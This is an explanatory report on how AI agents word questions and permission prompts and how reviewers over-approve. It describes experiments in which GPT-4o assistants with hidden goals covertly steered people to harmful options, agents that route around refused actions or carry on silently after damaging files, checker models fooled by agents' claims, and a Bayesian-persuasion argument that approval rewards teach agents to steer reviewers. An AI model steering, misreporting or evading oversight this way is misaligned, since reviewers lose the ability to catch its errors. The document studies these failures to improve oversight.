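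Some of that readiness was reasonable. The assistant used people's replies, so its answers suited them better, and the share of answers that people wanted changed for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%. This better fit could also explain part of the rise in accepted flawed answers, because someone who misses the mistake has one less reason to ask for a change. The drop in the share of people who named the mistake could be due to chance.

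The location of the mistakes is better evidence that people checked less. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed answer when the mistake was in a topic the questions had touched on, and 43% did when it was elsewhere. Among people who got no questions, 39% accepted a flawed answer, so nearly all the extra acceptance concerned topics the assistant had asked about. People also named those mistakes less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

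Zheng and colleagues suggest that this comes from an ordinary habit of using questions and answers in conversation to establish that people understand each other well enough to move on. Someone who has said how they want the lock installed, and then sees that choice in the answer, may feel that installation is settled, even though the question didn't cover the deadline. Participants who answered questions did report feeling better understood and less need to double-check, but they didn't trust the assistant more in general.

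Another possible explanation is that people skimmed the paragraphs that matched their wishes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the assistant always used the replies it got. The difference hardly matters for a working agent, which would also use the replies. If the database assistant asks which account number to keep and then requests approval for the merge, the reviewer may check the birth dates less closely than if the assistant hadn't asked about the account number.

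The participants weren't making a real purchase, which may have made them careless. The mistakes also took some care to find. In a pilot with 21 people, only six caught a broken requirement, and only one caught a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. Asking people about their habits wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

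Other kinds of question can make people more careful. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an AI asked people reflective questions about its suggestions, and they became more likely to follow the correct suggestions and less likely to follow the wrong ones. The effect probably differs from that of clarifying questions because reflective questions make people think about whether the AI is right rather than about what they want.

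### One dangerous command among many prompts

Agents that run commands ask for permission far more often than they ask about preferences. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

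Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as you would expect if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. But the early figure is just as worrying, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Sending fewer prompts should help, but at the early refusal rate, reviewers still wouldn't be a dependable safeguard.

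The decline over time is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts could have differed from the others, for example by working fast and clicking through everything. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

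The study didn't compare different ways of presenting a command, so it can't show whether wording affected the testers' answers. A split-ballot version could have given half the testers an extra sentence about what the command would delete. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate d′ or c. The testers may not have recognized the danger, or they may have been approving everything without looking.

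Anthropic has an interest in the result, because the announcement explains why Claude Code will now run by default in "auto mode," in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, and it looks better when people do poorly. The gap is too large to be explained by Anthropic's interest, because the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. But since Anthropic is replacing its prompts, it has little reason to find out whether better ones would have worked.

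People did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, though the setting was too different to compare the numbers directly. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and didn't recommend approval.

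Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the required ones and 40% of the extra ones. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent participants the rest, including all seven extra ones. They approved 46% of the extra ones. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about.

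Surprisingly, the people who had written their own rules were the most permissive. Part of the reason may be that the stricter people in this group had chosen "never" and so saw no prompts, which would leave mostly lenient people to answer them. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of the extra actions went through even when those the rules blocked are counted. Writing a rule may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the matter, as answering clarifying questions seems to. The study wasn't designed to test these explanations, and the researcher added more than half of this group later without random assignment, although the original members showed a similar pattern.

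Not every approval of an extra action was a mistake. Among people who decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome, but only 21% approved a public post saying that they were away. Rule-writers approved 24 of 56 extra actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, which is harder to excuse. Everyone saw the same prompts, so the study can't show how a recommendation would have changed these figures, but it does show that a neutral description isn't enough to stop people from approving things they said they didn't want.

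### Checking an answer that is already on the screen

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether more time and better sources would solve the problem, using difficult two-choice questions about medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on 75% of them, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people gave their best guess on four questions and then discussed each with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Before the discussion, half of them read the model's arguments for both answers. Participants got 71% of their final answers right, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

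Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve people's overall accuracy, but they moved less toward the model's answer and did better on the questions where the model was wrong. That last result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, it matters more for approvals than overall accuracy does, because the point of asking a reviewer is to catch the cases where the agent is wrong.

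The second experiment gave people far more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated which answer was right, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. Participants were slightly less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

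The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. A person who finds a source that supports one claim in the AI's explanation may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the mistake is elsewhere in the explanation.

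Another possible reason is that online sources may also be misleading on the questions that misled GPT-4, so people could have gone wrong without seeing its answer. Ten additional people did the same research with no AI answer and also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more, and two of them, with about 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer lowered the others' scores, but it would be worth testing with a larger group.

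Experts also thought that only about 40% of the suggestions about what to look up were likely to help, so the experiment doesn't rule out that better guidance would work. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

The assistants in those experiments were sometimes wrong, but they weren't designed to get a particular answer. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some assistants were given a goal that conflicted with the user's interests. The 233 participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, a harmful fitness tracker might have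 a low price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was told to give unbiased help. Another was told to steer people covertly toward a particular harmful option, and a third got the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

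In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option 42% of the time after talking with the assistant that had only a hidden goal, and 13% of the time after talking with the neutral one. For purchases, they switched about 60% of the time after talking with the hidden-goal assistant. The paper reports the neutral assistant's rate for purchases as 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract, but the gap is large either way. Adding the list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched, so GPT-4o could evidently steer them without it.

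Few people noticed that an assistant had a hidden goal, and most rated these assistants as helpful. In their comments about the purchases, 13% of those who had talked with the simpler assistant and 29% of those who had talked with the one given the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

Nobody spent real money, and a ten-turn conversation gives an assistant many more chances to persuade someone than a short approval request does. The researchers also gave the assistant its hidden goal, a scoring system for achieving it, and a profile of each person's personality. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant with a reason to prefer one answer can often get it without the person realizing, but not that assistants ordinarily manipulate people. This finding is relevant to whether an assistant should state its preference openly.

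### Should the assistant say what it recommends?

Suppose the database assistant has concluded that the two accounts belong to one customer. It could tell the reviewer this at the start. It could instead ask for the reviewer's judgment before giving its own, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Or it could present the evidence for and against each possibility without ever giving a view, which is called evaluative AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the last two approaches as ways to get people to reach their own conclusions.

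The main argument for giving a recommendation is that it can help people decide. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical staff in simulated emergencies made better decisions with an AI's summary of the information and its recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone didn't significantly change their accuracy. A recommendation that conflicted with someone's first impression often made them reconsider that impression, and a summary was less likely to do so.

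In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 intensive care doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and randomly varied the kind of advice the doctors saw. A panel of five experts had already rated the possible treatments. The AI did badly on these cases, as the last column shows.

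| What the doctors saw | Chose a best-rated treatment | Would have chosen one by always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their lead over the other two groups could be due to chance. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a direct recommendation wasn't the riskiest format when the advice was poor. Several doctors said the advice made them think harder. Some of those who saw several options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

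It's unclear whether this would carry over to approval requests. The doctors could choose among 14 to 16 treatments, and they often improved on bad advice by picking one close to the recommendation, such as the same amount of fluid with a different drug plan. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a merge can't make that kind of adjustment. Doctors were also more likely to choose the exact treatment recommended (27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice), and this effect wasn't significantly weaker when the advice was poor. Approval requests might get more of the benefit if reviewers could also change the proposed action.

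The other argument for giving a recommendation is candor. An assistant that has reached a conclusion but asks a neutral question is hiding that conclusion from the reviewer. The conclusion may still influence which facts it mentions and in what order, and the reviewer can't allow for a preference they don't know about. Sabour and colleagues' results make this a realistic worry, although they didn't test whether people would have resisted an assistant that disclosed its goal.

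However, the assistant can be candid without speaking first. A doctor giving a second opinion can ask what a colleague thinks before sharing their own view without being dishonest. Under this argument, the assistant may delay giving its recommendation, but it may not hide it permanently or deny having one when asked.

### What people do once they have seen a recommendation

The reason to delay or withhold a recommendation is that it changes how people judge everything else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

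In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it for advice. The rates were similar when the advice appeared on the screen automatically, at 35% without it and 1% with it. In another experiment, access to AI reduced how often people answered correctly from 28% to 10%, while their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying them ten cents for each right answer and charging ten cents for each wrong one helped only a little.

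Because the advice was wrong by design, these figures don't show how much harm a mostly accurate assistant would do. They do suggest that a "don't know" option is of little use if the assistant has already given its answer. The hospital rules let doctors reply "unable to determine." If an agent offers the same option but states its own conclusion above it, reviewers may almost never choose it.

Expertise gives reviewers a little protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people both made more wrong decisions about tutoring with a wrong suggestion from an AI than without it. When they saw the AI's label without an explanation, tutors were wrong on 66% of those questions and lay people on 76%.

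In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much of it before saying yes as people with no AI. A recommendation reduced the amount of evidence people required, even when they could also explore other interpretations, and reduced it most when it came with an explanation. So showing balanced evidence next to a recommendation may not cancel the recommendation's effect, although arguments for both answers did seem to weaken the AI's influence in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment.

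Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias," which is a little strong because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (c of about 1.2). The recommendations made people less cautious, but not reckless.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary of customer reviews for products such as a camera and a dog leash, before or after some of the reviews. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their opinion more. An agent's developer therefore can't rely on reviewers to report how much a recommendation swayed them.

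Asking for the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's answer only partly prevents that answer from steering them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's number, whether the change made their estimate better or worse. They moved further under time pressure.

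Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But the experts didn't move less when the AI was wrong. Still, asking first leaves a record of what the person thought beforehand. A company could compare those first answers with what later proved true to learn whether its reviewers know anything that the agent doesn't.

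### Different answers for different requests

For a question of fact, the assistant should generally wait for the reviewer's answer before giving its own view. It asks because the reviewer may know something that isn't in the files, and stating a conclusion first makes the reviewer less likely to use that knowledge or admit they have none. If the accounts belong to a father and son and the clerk reviewing them has met both, asking "How many customers do these accounts belong to?" gives the clerk a fair chance to say so.

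Withholding the assistant's view makes less sense if the reviewer can only look at the same records as the assistant. The reviewer's independent judgment may then be a rushed repeat of the assistant's work, and the assistant would be more useful if it reported its conclusion, the evidence and the main reason for doubt. Withholding its view also does more harm as the assistant becomes more accurate, because reviewers who don't know that view will reject more correct proposals.

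After the reviewer answers, the assistant should give its own view, whether or not the two agree. If it speaks up only when they disagree, it is in effect asking again after an unwelcome answer, and reviewers will soon learn which answers let them move on. The doctors' experience suggests that a conflicting view can help people reconsider, but the assistant should also give the evidence for its view.

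A question purely about preference has no right answer for the assistant to know. Recommending standard or express shipping gives customers little information about what they want, and the recommendation may become the starting point for their choice. The only good reason to recommend one is evidence about the person, such as their last five choices, and the assistant can state that evidence instead.

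Many choices that look like matters of preference also depend on facts. A programmer choosing between two designs may want whichever will be easier to maintain, and the assistant may know better which one that is. It can ask what matters most to the programmer, then recommend a design on that basis. Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the programmer will then check the recommendation less carefully, so the assistant should also point out any requirements its questions didn't cover.

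When an agent asks for permission, it can hardly hide its recommendation. A reviewer who reads "May I merge these accounts?" can tell that the agent is ready to merge them, even if the word "recommended" is removed from the button. To be honest with the reviewer, the agent should state its view openly, along with what could go wrong. None of these experiments compared permission prompts with and without a recommendation, so this argument rests on reasoning alone.

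A recommendation is useful here only if the agent sometimes advises against an action or says it isn't sure. If all 50 prompts in an afternoon are labeled "recommended," the label can't help the reviewer find the dangerous one. Asking for the reviewer's judgment first isn't practical for every prompt. Benk and Miller's participants took about 20 seconds longer per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation than when they were given one, which would add more than 15 minutes over 50 prompts. It makes more sense to do this only for the few actions that would be hard or impossible to undo.

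## What deployed assistants ask and how people respond

Programming agents are the easiest deployed assistants to study, because their makers document how the agents ask questions and some of the code is public. The agents use permission prompts to ask the programmer whether they may run a command or change a file. They may also ask for approval of a plan before starting work, or ask multiple-choice questions about what the programmer wants.

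How often permission prompts appear depends on the settings. According to OpenAI, its programming agent Codex has an "Auto" setting in which it edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking. It still asks before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build Codex into their own products, lists the answers a person can give when Codex asks to run a command: accept it once, accept it for the rest of the session, accept it and add a standing rule, decline it, or cancel. The prompt doesn't have to include a reason for the command. With Anthropic's toolkit, developers can also let people edit a command before approving it, or refuse it and suggest something else. Those extra answers are worth having, since the doctors in the sepsis experiment often improved on bad advice by adjusting it.

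Plan approvals cover much more work with one answer. A Real Python tutorial shows that the choices in Codex are "Yes, implement this plan" and "No, stay in Plan mode." In *What is plan mode* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher quotes Claude Code's instructions for writing a plan, which included "Include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives." That makes the plan quicker to read, but the person approving it has to think of the alternatives without help.

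A change to Codex co-written by Nick Baumann of OpenAI went further by having the agent show a short summary of its plan with only one listed option, "Approve." Anyone who wanted to edit the plan had to choose "None of the above." Codex may no longer work this way, but the design has the same weakness as the hospital query that offers one diagnosis plus "other." It also makes asking for a small correction look like rejecting the whole plan.

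### The recommended option goes first

Anthropic's multiple-choice format allows up to four questions at a time, and Codex's allows up to three. GitHub (2026) and Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describe similar tools, both called "ask_user," in the two companies' programming agents.

The instructions that come with these tools cover how the model should lay out the options. In *Feat*, the January 2026 change that added the question tool to Codex, Shijie Rao told the model to put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. This text comes from an outside developer's copy of the open-source code, so OpenAI may have revised it since. In OpenAI's *Feat*, a later change to the same tool, a sample question is "Proceed with the plan?" and the label on its first answer is "Yes (Recommended)."

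Claude Code appears to follow the same convention. An unofficial copy of its code, *source dump of claude code*, contains nearly the same instruction, but it applies only if Claude recommends a specific option. Rao's wording implies that there is a recommendation, so a model following it might recommend an option without a good reason to prefer it.

The table compares both products' multiple-choice questions with the hospital rules.

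| | Hospital rules | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | None added by the sender | "(Recommended)" on one option | The same, if Claude recommends one |
| Order | Not used to steer | Recommended option first | The same, if Claude recommends one |
| Free-text answer | Always available | Optional | Always available |
| "Cannot tell" | Required in some yes/no questions | No standard option | No standard option, but people can type it |
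| Cited evidence | Required, with its source | No separate field | No separate field |
| Repeat requests | Not to override an answer | In planning, keeps asking until the goal is clear | Claude gets the reason for a refused action and may try another way |

The first two rows show direct conflicts. A hospital that put the best-paid diagnosis at the top and marked it "recommended" would break its profession's rules twice. People reading a list on a screen tend to choose items near the top, so the position and the label probably both steer them toward that diagnosis.

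The convention can still suit programming, where many of the questions are about design and an open recommendation can help. It is harder to defend for facts that only the person knows. Under OpenAI's *plan prompt*, a set of instructions for Codex's planning mode, the model must look up anything it can find in the project and ask only about the rest. This is a good rule, but it means that when a factual question reaches the programmer, the model couldn't find the answer and so has little basis for recommending one.

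Under the same instructions, Codex should go ahead with its recommended option if the programmer doesn't answer a question about preferences, and record the choice in the plan as an assumption. Recording it is fair, because the programmer can still object when reading the plan. But a programmer who was away from the keyboard will end up with the same design as one who agreed. Anthropic's toolkit instead lets a question wait indefinitely.

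The evidence row may matter most, because Rao's format leaves little room for evidence. It limits the question to a single sentence, each label to five words, and each explanation to one short sentence. That is enough for "Which database should I use?" but not for two birth dates, their sources and the reason they might differ. The model may also shorten the text it is given. In *Structured Input Showdown*, a comparison in which a developer specified the exact text of the questions, Claude Code abbreviated long descriptions and Codex often cut them to bare keywords. A developer who writes a neutral question therefore can't assume that people will see it as written.

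### Why people approve commands but reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading, and the second as a sign that they review other kinds of requests more carefully. The figures could also have several other explanations.

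The simplest explanation for users' 97% approval rate is that most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a reviewer who judged every command perfectly would approve 99%, while one who refused three in a hundred at random would approve 97%, as users do. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether users are careless. Better evidence of carelessness comes from the study in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

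Plans may also be easier to judge than commands, which are written for a computer. A plan describes in ordinary language what the programmer asked for, and the programmer knows best what that was. A programmer can reject a plan because they had something else in mind, without finding any mistake in it.

Refusing a plan also means something different from refusing a command. Refusing a command interrupts work that the person wants finished, whereas people using Codex choose "No, stay in Plan mode" to ask for a small change. If Claude Code's figures include such requests as rejections, many of the 39% could be ordinary editing.

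Frequency may also explain the difference between prompts and plans. Anthropic says developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to the prompts, and people see far fewer plans. The paid testers' decline over a session fits this explanation, but they did badly from the start, so frequency can't be the only cause.

Finally, the people and the prompts in the two groups differ. Someone who uses planning mode has often chosen to review the work in advance. Many users have switched off the prompts they found tiresome, so the remaining prompts disproportionately go to people who haven't done so or concern commands that no rule covers.

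All of these probably contribute, but the published logs don't show how much each one does. Anthropic could learn more from its own data by comparing how people respond to the same command when it is the first prompt of a session and when it is the fiftieth. To find out whether plans get more attention because they are readable, it would have to describe the same commands in plain language to a random half of users.

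Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that people approved 93% of prompts. The rise to 97% could mean that people had become less careful, that Claude was proposing fewer bad commands, or that Anthropic had counted differently.

### Approving a command without seeing its effect

Some approvals go wrong because the prompt leaves out information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents damaging or leaking files, or having flaws that would allow it. Most come from public bug trackers. Confirmed harm is described in 158 of the reports, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm.

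The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

In one of their examples, Codex was asked to replace the word "hello" in a single file. It responded, "Would you like to run the following command?" and showed a long line of code that would check for the file, make the replacement and then search for the old and new words. The question is neutral, but a reviewer would have to decode the line to learn that it changes one word, and few people will do that many times a day.

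The prompt also offered "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i." The command sed -i edits files in place, so this answer would also allow later edits to other files. A person who wants one word changed could easily give much wider permission to avoid another interruption.

Short commands can be just as uninformative. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a command builds a project containing a malicious component that then reads the user's private login key.

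These reports can't measure how often approvals fail, because people file them when they lose files, not when a prompt works. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. An AI agent did much of the initial labeling, and the researchers reviewed its output. Besides problems with user review, they counted errors by the model in 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software in 218. Still, the reports show that a neutrally worded prompt can leave someone unable to make a sensible choice.

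Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved files or secrets that the user couldn't fully recover. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. A reviewer therefore can't count on the agent to report a bad result afterward, which makes it more important for the request to describe the likely effects.

### What people say they check, and what they catch

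In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software workers how they handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

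People said they pay more attention when an action seems risky. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it depends on the prompt making the risk visible. A command like "python3 setup.py" can delete files without containing the word "delete", so someone watching for that word won't stop to check it.

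The respondents volunteered and reported their own behavior, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Most people in the experiment on clarifying questions also said they check details, but many missed the mistakes.

Salerno and colleagues point out a problem with adaptive systems, which learn from past approvals what to allow in the future. If someone approved the last 40 requests because they were tired or in a hurry, the system will learn a preference the person doesn't have. An agent could then stop asking because of approvals the person gave without thinking.

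Refusals can be misread too. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Suppose a clerk refuses to let a database assistant merge two customer accounts because they belong to a father and son. The assistant might then move the son's orders into the father's account, which isn't called a merge but does the same harm. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. An assistant could also ask why the person refused.

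Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what people catch when they review finished work. In a laboratory, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six small tasks with a programming agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a mistake, called a silent defect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

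Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. So asking reviewers "Are you confident?" before they approve something would probably catch few of these mistakes.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether people fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 where they didn't. This doesn't show that forcing people to wait would help, because finding and repairing a mistake itself takes time. Frequent agent users did no better than others, but skilled Python programmers did, which suggests that knowing the subject helps more than being used to the tool.

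A visible failure may make people more alert, but a single correct task afterwards may be enough to end the effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the result needs repeating.

In earlier interviews with 12 other people, several said they would approve commands or type "fix this" while checking only whether the final result worked. In a log of such a session, they would appear to have been involved throughout.

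### Asking less often

Developers have responded to these problems mainly by asking people less. The strongest argument for this is that people bypass prompts that annoy them, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automated check is no review at all, rather than careful human review. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off altogether.

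Claude Code's auto mode allows actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project without further review. A separate model checks riskier actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. A blind line-up follows similar logic. Human reviewers lack this protection because the agent often writes the text they read.

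In Anthropic's early tests, the full check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for the company's employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be quite a bit higher or lower.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR," meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A person's yes to a leading question could mislead the check in the same way, so the wording of the remaining questions matters just as much with automation.

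Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference favors auto mode, but it doesn't show that switching modes would reduce harm, because users chose which mode to work in. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would raise its figure even if they reviewed well. The safety systems could also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode.

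Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved. A checking model can use only what the user has said, and users leave out a lot, such as which files matter to them and how much risk they'll accept. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. These are good reasons to ask people about some things, but they don't show that asking about every command helps.

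Another approach is to let people decide after they can see what happened. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files changed, deleted or renamed instead of guessing the effects from commands. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still awaiting the user's decision. The file system can't undo the reading of a secret, so it still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The researchers didn't test whether people would spot the harmful changes in the final list for those three tasks, and the laboratory results on silent defects suggest that people might miss them.

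*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use programming agents, recommends confirming the goal and scope before work starts and showing which files an action will touch. It hypothesizes that such previews lead to better decisions, but leaves this for others to test. It also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would have trouble learning afterward whether their approvals had been sound.

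With fewer prompts, people are left with the harder questions. They still have to choose between designs, approve plans and supply facts that aren't in the files. In auto mode, they are also asked about some of the actions the check has blocked, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. People may read these requests more carefully because there are fewer of them, but wrongly approving one will usually do more harm than wrongly approving a routine command.

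### What developers' principles say

Anthropic and OpenAI publish general principles on how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, forbids manipulation that bypasses a person's reasoning. It also counts creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. Under its test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

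That would rule out the merge request that leaves out the birth dates, but not a "(Recommended)" label, which influences the reviewer openly. It also wouldn't help much with a slant the model hasn't detected, such as a list of options that lacks "these are two customers."

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The 2025 version told models not to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. A rule against pursuing the model's own agenda does not clearly cover an agent that words a confirmation request to get a yes, because the agent may only be trying to finish the job the user gave it.

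These principles are too general to settle whether the preferred option should come first, whether people need an "I can't tell" button, or when an agent may ask again. In practice, a sentence or two in a tool's instructions determines where the preferred option appears for everyone who uses the product.

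## Why rewarding approval produces steering questions

An assistant can learn to steer people even if nobody tells it to. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. If the reward is a reviewer's approval, training favors whatever wording gets approved more often, including questions that leave out a good reason to say no.

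### Doubling the approvals without lying

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and draws correct conclusions from the results. The paper's numerical example applies equally well to approvals.

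Suppose the database assistant proposes 100 merges. In 30 of them, the two accounts belong to the same customer, and the other 70 merges are bad. The reviewer knows these proportions but not which merges are good. They approve a merge if it has at least a 50% chance of being good, which is sensible if a wrong approval and a wrong refusal do equal harm.

Without more information, the reviewer gives every merge a 30% chance of being good, so they refuse them all. If the assistant discloses everything it knows, and that is enough to show whether each merge is good, the reviewer approves the 30 good ones and refuses the rest.

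Now suppose the assistant reports only whether each merge "passes." It passes every good merge and a share q of the bad ones. The chance that a passing merge is good is then

30 / (30 + 70q).

This stays at 50% or above as long as no more than 30 bad merges pass, so the assistant can set q at 3/7. Then 60 merges pass, half of them good, and the reviewer approves all 60. The other 40 are certainly bad, and the reviewer refuses them.

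The assistant has doubled its approvals without saying anything false. In practice, it could do this just by leaving out the birth dates and saying that a pair "passes" when the names and phone numbers match, which could be true of every real duplicate and also of 30 pairs of relatives.

The reviewer knows that half the passing merges are bad, but the report doesn't help them. They make 30 mistakes, as many as if they had rejected every merge without reading anything. Their approval doesn't help the company either, because they approve every merge that passes, and the assistant already knew which ones passed.

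The 40 honest failures make "passes" believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car isn't for them and so gains credibility with the rest. An assistant that sometimes advises against a merge may therefore still be steering the reviewer.

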